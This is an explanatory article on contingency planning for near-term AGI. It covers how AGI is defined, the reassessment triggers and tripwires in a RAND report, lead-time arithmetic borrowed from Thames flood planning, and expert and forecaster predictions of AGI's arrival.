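# Contingency Planning for Near-Term AGI and the Evidence That Should Trigger Reassessment

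## What contingency plans and reassessment triggers are

Contingency planning for near-term AGI means preparing for the possibility that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do for pay, arrives within a few years. A contingency plan sets out who would act, and with what authority and means. Since nobody knows whether or when AGI will arrive, planners are advised to include reassessment triggers, which are observations, named in advance, that require a decision-maker to review the plan.

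This version of the advice comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND. They disclose that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) wrote most of the prose from the lead researcher's outlines, and that the human authors directed, corrected and fact-checked it. The errors they caught included citations of papers that do not exist. The report synthesises published work and presents no new data, so its recommendations depend on its arguments and the studies it cites.

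### What counts as AGI

Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. This definition depends only on task performance, not on whether the system pursues its own goals or has already changed the economy. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in almost the same way but requires "highly autonomous" systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* treats autonomy as a second condition in addition to breadth. A report on Europe by RAND (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations counts only cognitive work, which excludes plumbing and nursing.

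Precise definitions matter when money depends on them. For years, a clause in OpenAI's agreements with its investor Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording over time. The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle a contract. According to press reports from December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This test differs from the charter's because a system could outperform people at most jobs and still earn little if rivals sold something just as good, while a narrower product with no rivals could earn the full sum. In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure again so that an independent panel of experts would verify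 any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they announced payments that would continue regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

A ministry whose plan took effect "when AGI arrives" could not have told in September 2026 whether the plan was in force. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, as reported by Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, agreed. Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. Two computer scientists, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, had already announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, because the language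 models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Others still deny that AGI has arrived, for instance because the models need to read vastly more than a person does to learn. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* collected both views.

### Why nobody can simply forecast the date

Sarma and colleagues list several obstacles to forecasting AGI that would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. AGI is a one-time event, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it correctly. People who do well on questions that resolve within a year may do badly on this one. They cite an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from laypeople's and from past failed predictions. Models that forecast AGI from computing power need an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and these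 estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A few small teams build these models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them.

Forecasts also affect what they predict. An early date attracts money and talent, which may bring the date closer, while a late one can make people complacent. Small changes in a question's wording also change the answers a lot. In one large survey, the median dates for machines able to do most human professions and for full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

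Forecasts still have some value. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and they take seriously that estimates from several different methods have all moved earlier. But they reject building policy around a particular year. They think planners should treat AGI as defence planners treat a conflict over Taiwan, as a plausible and grave scenario that is badly prepared for and needs a plan whatever its exact probability.

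The same reasoning appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the record of a roundtable of about 80 officials, researchers and industry figures at the US Capitol. Participants disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive, and some doubted that the concept was coherent enough to deserve policymakers' time, but they broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early. Since AGI may also come late, this follows only if preparation takes a long time and being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a short statement of its research centre's findings, supports the first condition, stating that the tools and plans for a crisis have to exist long before it happens.

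### Three stages that may lie years apart

"Arrival" also runs together events that can happen at very different times. Sarma and colleagues separate three:

- A capability exists. Some AI system can do the thing for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- The capability is in wide use, as part of products and everyday workflows.
- Society changes. Effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

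A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adopters by two to four decades. AI's effects may arrive sooner, because software spreads over existing networks and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own adoption. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming past delays will recur.

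The gap between the first stage and the second is hard to see from outside because it lies within a company. Days after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society recounts that, according to the company, an internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified it. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised it. OpenAI was already using a stronger model internally when the public was just getting access to Astra.

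### The recommendation and its rules of timing

RAND recommends making contingency plans for an early AGI, naming explicit triggers for reassessing them, and timing each kind of measure by the evidence relevant to it. The timing is based on the three stages, and Sarma and colleagues work it out for three domains.

Security and safety measures should follow demonstrated capabilities. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. Somebody outside the company therefore needs to test models before release, which takes access and skill. Sarma and colleagues add, however, that a new ability matters to the extent that it shifts the balance between attackers and defenders, and that practical obstacles may limit an ability that looks alarming in a test. For this domain they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines,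 because building evaluation capacity too early does far less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous capability.

Support for innovation should run continuously, with no reassessment trigger, regardless of when people expect AGI to arrive. Running research programmes, training specialists and building computing centres all take years, and stopping and restarting them with every new forecast wastes much of the investment.

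Help for workers can follow observed economic effects, such as displacement, falling wages or shifts in productivity. This is the most vulnerable of the three rules because, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that disruption unfolds over years. If AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable jobs to retrain for. Even if disruption were slower, better unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that move with the worker would take years of legislation and administration. The rule therefore makes sense only if governments build these programs now and use the statistics to decide when to activate them. The reason to separate these steps is lead time, the interval between an indicator (a quantity watched over time) reaching a given level and a measure taking effect.

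The paper concedes that the domains overlap in practice. For example, a single demonstration of an AI's hacking ability can raise security concerns and redirect investment in the same week.

### Triggers and tripwires

Sarma and colleagues give two sample triggers with the recommendation. The first would be met when AI systems can "autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects", and the second if "the percentage of AI research substantially automated by AI systems exceeds 50 percent". They write that in either case, the assumptions behind longer-timeline scenarios would need revision.

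Both triggers are far more concrete than the word AGI, but both leave details undefined. In the first, "multiweek" could refer to the time a skilled person would need or to the time the machine runs, and it is unclear how often the system must succeed or who picks the projects. In the second, it is unclear what the percentage is a percentage of. If AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code while humans choose every experiment, AI's share is well past half when measured by lines of code, but perhaps nowhere near half when measured by research decisions. Whether either trigger has already been met depends on how these details are defined, so an agency adopting them would have to write the definitions first.

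A trigger starts a review, which may conclude that nothing should change. A tripwire is stricter, because crossing it starts a response set in advance. The Microsoft clause was a tripwire whose response was the loss of rights, and the parties repeatedly changed its condition before removing it. AI companies use a narrower kind of tripwire. Their safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing models for severe risks, contain if-then commitments that stated safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" cybersecurity threshold of its framework, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI didn't need an agreed definition of AGI to make this judgment or act on it. Fried reported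 that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing once it judged that the model might reach that level, and that it limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of tripwires for governments. They observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, yet no single one of these events changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when they are crossed, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. These are fair points, but the same history could also be evidence of what happens when no response has been agreed beforehand. Whether some responses should be automatic remains in dispute.

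### Robust and timeline-contingent measures

Some measures need no trigger because they are worth taking whether AGI comes soon, late or never. These are robust measures, which policy papers often call "no-regret". The usual example is a government's capacity to test AI systems independently, which is useful for ordinary procurement and regulation even if progress stalls. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the idea to defence in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prioritise measures that avert strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, such as making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

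A timeline-contingent measure makes sense only if AGI comes within a certain period. Imposing strict safety requirements immediately makes sense if AGI is near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is not, so even inaction depends on a judgment about timing. These are the measures that need a reassessment trigger, because new evidence can turn a sensible policy into a mistake.

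The label "no-regret" is slightly overstated, because money and skilled staff spent on one preparation are not available for another. Sarma and colleagues also describe the case against overpreparing: premature rules can favour large incumbents over start-ups, discourage research in ways that can never be counted, and hold back defensive uses of AI, while an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any expense. If AGI came within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, many of the institutions Sarma and colleagues recommend would not be finished in time. They conclude that planners should start immediately and prioritise what can be done quickly.

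### Who plans, and what each can decide

Governments can pass laws, use emergency powers and set budgets. The RAND recommendation is addressed mainly to them, in particular to American agencies, Congress and the national security community. They have wider powers than any other planner, but when Astra appeared they had little formal power over the release of a new model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American pre-release review was voluntary and expressly excluded any power to require approval before release, and that Europe had no pre-release check. In crisis exercises run by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) and described in *Infinite Potential*, participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting edge favoured an aggressive response, which the US government could carry out only by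 bypassing its usual procedures. A plan has to specify in advance who may bypass them and on what evidence.

Investors decide where capital goes and on what terms. They can spread their holdings across scenarios where AGI arrives early and ones where it arrives late, refuse to finance a data centre that pays off in only one of them, or write conditions into contracts, as Microsoft did. Sarma and colleagues offer little to individual funds and care more about whether investors as a whole keep money in enough different scenarios, which no single investor controls.

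AI companies decide what to train, when to release it and to whom, and how well to guard it against theft. They also see the evidence first. The second sample trigger depends on records that only they hold, such as how many experiments AI agents run and how much of the code those agents write. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to track these figures in a common format that they could later share with regulators. They expect companies to be reluctant, because one that publishes its figures when others don't may help its competitors and invite regulation. They suggest voluntary industry commitments or agreements brokered by government to address this. They think outsiders would do far worse at inferring the level of automation from indirect signs.

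## How early a trigger has to be set

An agency that needs a year and a half to build a safeguard has to start at least that long before the danger appears. Its trigger therefore has to be set below the indicator level at which the danger is expected. How far below depends on how fast the indicator is rising and how long the work takes. Army planners and flood engineers worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AGI.

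### Planning when nobody agrees on the odds

Planners call the underlying condition deep uncertainty. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* defines it as a situation in which the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which outcomes matter most, or how probable the different inputs are. A car insurer faces only ordinary risk because it can estimate the odds from a long record of accidents, but a ministry preparing for AGI has no such record.

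Assumption-based planning grew out of RAND's work on long-range plans for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), Dewar, Builder and colleagues start with an existing plan and search it for assumptions that could fail. They then define signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption weakening. "Signpost" is an older term for a reassessment trigger. Planners can also take shaping actions to help keep an assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. Dewar's later book of the same title illustrates these terms with a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

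A good signpost can give years of warning. Dewar and colleagues retell a case from a book by Peter Schwartz. Planners at the oil company Shell were considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The investment assumed that gas prices would hold, but they could collapse if European countries dropped an informal agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their gas and oil markets. So the planners listed people who might lead an opening of the Soviet economy, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Eight years later the limit had still not fallen, though it looked likely to. Schwartz gives no details of how Shell responded.

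Political signposts are often less clear than this. Participants at an Army workshop imagined a world in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the main peacekeeper, but despite a concerted effort they could not name one event that would clearly mark the change. Technological signposts were easier to identify because a weapon has to be demonstrated before an army can field it, and the time between the two is roughly known.

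In robust decision making, analysts use computers to run a proposed strategy through a very large number of plausible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and use those to improve it. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) presented computer-based methods for policies whose effects reach far into the century. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts applying the method to AGI would look for the arrival dates that would make a given plan fail, instead of the most likely date. If a retraining scheme works for every date after 2032 and for none before, its designers know to watch for signs of an earlier arrival, and they don't have to agree on a forecast.

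Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, plan the order of measures by identifying each one's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date of that point, which they call the sell-by date, varies between scenarios and only has to be roughly right. They draw the measures as lines on a kind of metro map, with stations where planners can change lines. In their example, current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Action B would last only about five more years, while A and D would last the whole century. C would also last the century, except in one scenario, so a planner who chooses it has to know in advance where to change.

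There is little evidence that these methods work. Dewar and colleagues concede that watching one plan unfold cannot prove a planning method effective unless a competing plan runs in parallel, which nobody does with national plans. They instead judge the method by whether planners find it useful. The case for applying it to AGI therefore rests on its logic and its years of use elsewhere.

### Flood defence on the Thames

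London is the best documented of these places. Its Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates that close against storm tides. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) reports that planning and building the Barrier and its associated defences took 30 years after the North Sea flood of 1953. The German development agency, GIZ (2024), reports an estimate of 20 to 30 years for another major change to the defences. If London waited to start that change until the Barrier no longer sufficed, it would be exposed to flooding for decades.

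Ramsbottom and Reeder set out how England's Environment Agency would avoid this:

1. Choose indicators, such as the peak tide level or the number of times a year the Barrier closes.
2. For each, find the threshold at which the existing defences stop giving the required protection.
3. Choose a measure for that threshold and estimate how long it takes to plan and build.
4. Project the indicator forward to the date on which it will reach the threshold.
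5. Count back from that date by the lead time. The result is the decision point.

Because the projection may be wrong, they set the decision point earlier than the best estimate alone would suggest, then move it as new readings come in. In their example of faster sea-level rise, the decision to raise the defences downriver of the Barrier moves from 2030 to 2015, and the decision to improve the Barrier itself moves from 2070 to 2050.

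The thresholds are physical quantities. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the threshold for the upstream defences as an average of 50 Thames Barrier closures a year, because more closures would leave too little time for maintenance. Builders have to finish raising the defences before closures reach that average.

Even this well-understood system has needed large corrections. In 2008 Ramsbottom and Reeder assumed a limit of 70 closures, so the danger level has since come down. Newer climate data and a simulation of future closures, described in Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, led the Environment Agency to move its first deadline for raising London's defences from 2065 to 2050. The agency could absorb this 15-year correction because it still had more than two decades to do the work. To find such errors, it reviews the indicators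 every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. It intends to choose the Barrier's successor by 2040 and have it in place by 2070, which leaves the full 30 years.

Flood planners have advantages that AI planners mostly lack. Sea level rises slowly, tide gauges have recorded it for over a century, and engineers know how high the water must be to come over a wall. AI test scores rise much faster, and nobody knows with comparable confidence which score means a system has become dangerous.

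### A timing rule for fast growth

When an indicator rises by a fixed amount each year, counting back to the trigger takes only subtraction. Many AI indicators instead multiply each year, so the trigger has to be set surprisingly low.

Suppose that an indicator doubles every *d* months, and that a measure takes *L* months from the moment the indicator reaches the trigger, counting the time to measure, to decide and to build. During those months the indicator doubles *L*/*d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The measure is ready on time only if that growth carries the indicator from the trigger to the danger level and no further:

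trigger × 2^(*L*/*d*) = danger level

trigger = danger level × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

Suppose the indicator is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the danger begins at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that a safeguard takes 17 months: three to test and confirm the result, four to decide and ten to build. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow 5.4-fold in that period, so the trigger should be set near 30 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will grow 19-fold, and the agency would have to start when AI systems can complete tasks of about 8 hours, a single working day.

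| Lead time | Trigger if the indicator doubles every 7 months | Trigger if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 98 hours | 67 hours |
| 13 months | 44 hours | 17 hours |
| 17 months | 30 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |

Overestimating the doubling time does more harm than underestimating it, because the safeguard arrives late rather than early. An agency that assumes seven months and sets its trigger at 30 hours will have less than ten months to prepare, instead of 17, if the true figure is four. Its safeguard will arrive about seven months late. An agency that assumes four months when the true figure is seven will be ready about 13 months early. If testers measure a system's time horizon at half its true length, they will also see it cross the trigger one doubling time late.

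The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the doubling time will shrink, and a trigger calculated from past data will be too high. Planners can guard against this by using the shortest doubling time they find plausible, though they will then often act earlier than necessary.

Planners control the lead time. An agency that has already drafted its rules, hired its testers and signed its contracts might need five months instead of 17. It could then wait for a time horizon of 67 or even 98 hours, when the evidence would be much better. For the Thames, Ramsbottom and Reeder likewise recommend starting design work early, reserving land for defences that may never be needed, and laying foundations that can carry a higher wall.

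Some measures take longer to put in place the later they are started. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, wants the United States to prepare now for an agreement with China that would limit the training of new AI models. Each side would have to check that the other was complying, which becomes harder as the world's stock of AI chips grows and China makes more of its own. Marsh proposes a registry of chips and a plan for refitting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. The refitting alone would require a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. As the lead time for such a measure grows, its trigger has to be set at a lower level of the indicator, which is rising in the meantime.

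RAND's first sample trigger is the completion of multiweek software projects. That may be a good reason to drop the assumption that AGI is decades away. But if the ability to complete such projects is already dangerous, as in the example above, the trigger leaves no lead time.

The choice of indicator can recover some lead time. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) discusses the Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for climate change. It distinguishes indicators of driving forces, such as global sea level, from indicators of performance, such as flood damage. Sea level gives a clearer and earlier signal, but flood damage is more convincing to officials because it is what they are trying to prevent. The paper recommends signals that are measurable, timely, reliable, convincing, and connected to an institution that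 can act on them, but these criteria conflict. A count of successful AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would persuade almost any legislature, but it would arrive after the safeguard was needed. Figures on the computing power that companies put into training would be available earlier, but few legislatures would find them persuasive.

### When waiting is worth it

The timing rule gives the last moment to start. Whether a measure is worth starting at all depends on its cost. A simple rule is to act if

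probability of the event × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

Suppose a safeguard costs $4 billion and would prevent $50 billion in losses from an attack that has a 10 percent chance of happening. The expected saving is $5 billion, so acting now gains $1 billion on average.

Waiting may be better still. If a year's delay would reveal for certain whether the attack was coming, and the safeguard would still work, the government would pay for it only in the one case out of ten where it was needed. The expected gain would be 10 percent of $46 billion, or $4.6 billion. But a safeguard built late may avoid less of the loss, and if it avoids less than $14 billion, acting now is better. Acting now is also better if the evidence is poor. If the warning failed to appear in four attacks out of five, the expected gain from waiting would fall to about $0.9 billion. A government should therefore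 wait only if better evidence will arrive while the safeguard can still work.

Dewar and colleagues reach the same condition without probabilities, which is useful when people can't agree on them. They ask whether there will be a warning before the assumption fails. If the warning will come early enough to act on, planners can wait. If it would come too late, they should consider acting now. If there will be no warning, waiting is safe only when the action is quick enough to help after the assumption has failed.

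Few choices are all or nothing, either. Spending a small part of the $4 billion on designs and staff can let planners wait longer before committing the rest.

### Whether preparing too much is the smaller mistake

Many advocates of early planning argue that preparing too little is far worse than preparing too much. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point to the attacks of September 11, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events but had not planned for the most challenging outcomes, and had to improvise. The examples are telling but selective, because all three crises happened. A fair count would also include crises that governments prepared for at great expense but that never came.

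Sarma and colleagues set out the case for and against preparing early. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm will be easy to see and people will know whom to blame. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the testing facilities, specialists and monitoring funded by an early start will still be useful. But the downsides of overpreparing, described earlier, are spread thinly and appear late, so officials can easily underestimate them. Rules that hamper openly released models could also concentrate power in a few companies.

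The objection that the argument can justify any expense rests partly on arithmetic, because even a tiny probability of a large enough loss will outweigh any cost. But the rule should count only the loss that a measure would avoid, which may be close to zero however terrible the catastrophe. People can also cite the same catastrophe in support of opposite policies, and the size of the stakes doesn't show which policy would reduce the danger. For example, Marsh thinks that strengthening America's position against China might bring China to the negotiating table, or might make a deal less likely and the race more dangerous.

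The asymmetry holds for some measures but hasn't been shown to hold for others. A government can shrink a testing team it set up too early, and the staff will have learned something. A licensing system is harder to undo, because the companies that hold licences gain from keeping competitors out. Anyone who uses the asymmetry to justify a costly or lasting rule has to show that it holds for that rule.

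The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want to move policy away from AGI altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, so they would not trust a cost rule that needs one. They recommend building resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, through measures such as better cyber defences, AI incident reporting and technical expertise in government. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved companies because they think this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

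Most of their list would also appear on a list of robust measures, so the practical disagreement is limited to the drastic measures that make sense only if AGI is near. That disagreement depends on whether serious harm requires wide adoption. If it does, institutions can learn as AI spreads, and resilience will mostly be enough. If a single model can do great damage while it is still inside one company, or in the hands of one attacker, the slow spread of AI through the economy offers no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point here, which Sarma and colleagues accept, is that showing an ability in a test does not mean a model can use it to cause harm in a defended world. Resilience also takes time to build, however. Replacing the old software in hospitals and power grids takes years, which is a reason to begin before any trigger.

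### Whether innovation support needs a trigger

Sarma and colleagues are right that stopping and restarting research programmes is wasteful, but by exempting innovation support from triggers they overlook how investment affects timing. They count computing power and capital among the better predictors of progress. If more of either brings AGI closer, subsidising the largest computing centres shortens the doubling time. In the worked example, cutting the doubling time from seven months to four lowers the trigger from 30 hours to 8. If a government paid for that acceleration but kept the 30-hour trigger, its safeguard would come seven months late.

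Public funding has an uncertain effect on the pace of AI development. If private companies would have built the same data centres anyway, a subsidy affects where they are built, and perhaps which country leads, but hardly affects when AGI arrives. Training specialists, developing tests and funding research on defences help offset any acceleration by shortening the time needed to prepare safeguards. Continuous public support is therefore defensible, but a large increase in support for frontier development should at least prompt a review of the safety timetable, even if the funding continues.

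### Why agreement may never come

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that experts will not come to agree that AGI is close. If he is right, a government cannot wait for their agreement before acting. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, but only 10 percent did when two actors in the room ignored it. People who see smoke look to others to learn whether it would be foolish to react. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too.

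Yudkowsky argued that AI progress produces many warning signs but no clear signal that AGI is near. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Each new AI result will look impressive to some experts and irrelevant to others until AGI arrives.

The divided reception of GPT-6 Astra fits this prediction but supports it only modestly, because the dispute was partly about definitions. The argument is also weaker against triggers than against waiting for consensus. An agency that has written down a test, a success rate and a figure of 30 hours has tried to create the missing alarm. It doesn't need everyone to agree about AGI when the trigger is met, but it needs the authority to act while others still disagree.

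### Should the response be automatic?

Sarma and colleagues want triggers to be "concrete and tied to observable indicators". In a later chapter they warn against treating indicators as trip wires, and write that their value lies in continuing assessment, "not in pre-committing to specific responses". The two passages are compatible if a trigger only starts a review. But the recommendation includes no deadline for the review, no one assigned to conduct it, and no default if the reviewers cannot agree. An indicator that doubles every four months would almost triple during a six-month review.

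The first advantage of a tripwire is that it removes this delay. In the worked example, deciding took four of the 17 months. If officials made the decision beforehand, the trigger could rise from 30 hours to 44, or from 8 to 17, and the government would act on better evidence. A tripwire also binds people before they know who will lose by it. Once a company's model is close to a threshold, the company has a strong incentive to argue that the threshold is in the wrong place. Companies' own if-then commitments rest on the same idea, and Sarma and colleagues describe the logic of those commitments with approval.

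The case against tripwires is that nobody can write a good one far enough ahead. A government that had tied emergency measures to the first AI system to pass a bar exam would have triggered them years ago, for a system that could not do a lawyer's job. False alarms waste money and make the next alarm easier to ignore. A company that runs its own tests can also manipulate a tripwire by choosing settings that keep its model just below the threshold. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent, which for AI would mean tests run by outsiders. Tripwires also don't bind parties who can rewrite them, as the repeated changes to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft showed.

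Flood planners use both preset actions and reassessment. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues normally use a trigger to start an action that the plan already specifies, and reserve a full reassessment for when the plan's critical assumptions are clearly no longer valid. In practice, officials have kept more discretion. The Dutch Delta Programme appointed ten experts to look for signals, and they gave early warning that sea level might rise faster than the programme had assumed. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen report that the programme responded with more research and did not speed up its works. That was reasonable because the planners had decades to act.

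When there are only months to act, it is better to divide responses by how much harm a mistake would do. Closer testing, reports to ministers and the release of money already set aside would do little harm if mistaken and are easy to reverse, so they can start automatically. Restrictions on a model's release, or emergency powers, could take effect on a fixed date unless a named official publishes reasons for stopping them. Officials would keep the final say, but a failure to decide would no longer delay the response.

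## Forecasts and expert surveys of when AGI will arrive

A forecast would be the simplest trigger to write down. For example, a government could promise to review its plans once most experts expected AGI within ten years. That would work only if the experts were forecasting the same thing and had a decent record of accuracy.

### The main forecasts

RAND takes its main survey figure from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. The date for a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation, was 2116, down from 2164. These answers are now more than three years old, too old for planners to treat as current.

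AI Impacts published its next survey round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people has moved to 2042, and the date for full automation to 2098. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less there.

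An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably take over every occupation. Yet the survey's dates for these two milestones are 56 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date, for occupations, to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but the survey asked when occupations could be automated, not when employers would automate them. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

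In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) about AGI. Its demanding definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

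Those dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panelists' median probability for that was 80 percent. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80 percent gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039, which is 13 years away, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. On these figures, AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

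Forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, give much earlier dates. By mid-2026, about 1,900 of them had a median of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. A weaker version of the question had a median of September 2027. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the criteria, a general system must pass a Turing test, show robotic skills and score highly on two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of programming. A system could meet all four criteria and still be unable to replace most workers. Forecasting platforms need criteria that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

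Company leaders give the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, as described earlier, believe that AGI has already arrived. These leaders see unreleased models, but such predictions also help them raise money. Investors make similar predictions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, which ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, but he gave no definition for this one, and Lee asks how he will grade it.

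### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasts of AGI can't be checked yet, but many forecasts of smaller steps can now be checked. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in an earlier tournament had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent.

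Forecasts about research mathematics were further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had a median date of about 2054 for a feat of this kind. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026 (OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem), 28 years earlier, though formal validation could take several years.

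The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest time horizon, at 80 percent success, that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both median forecasts.

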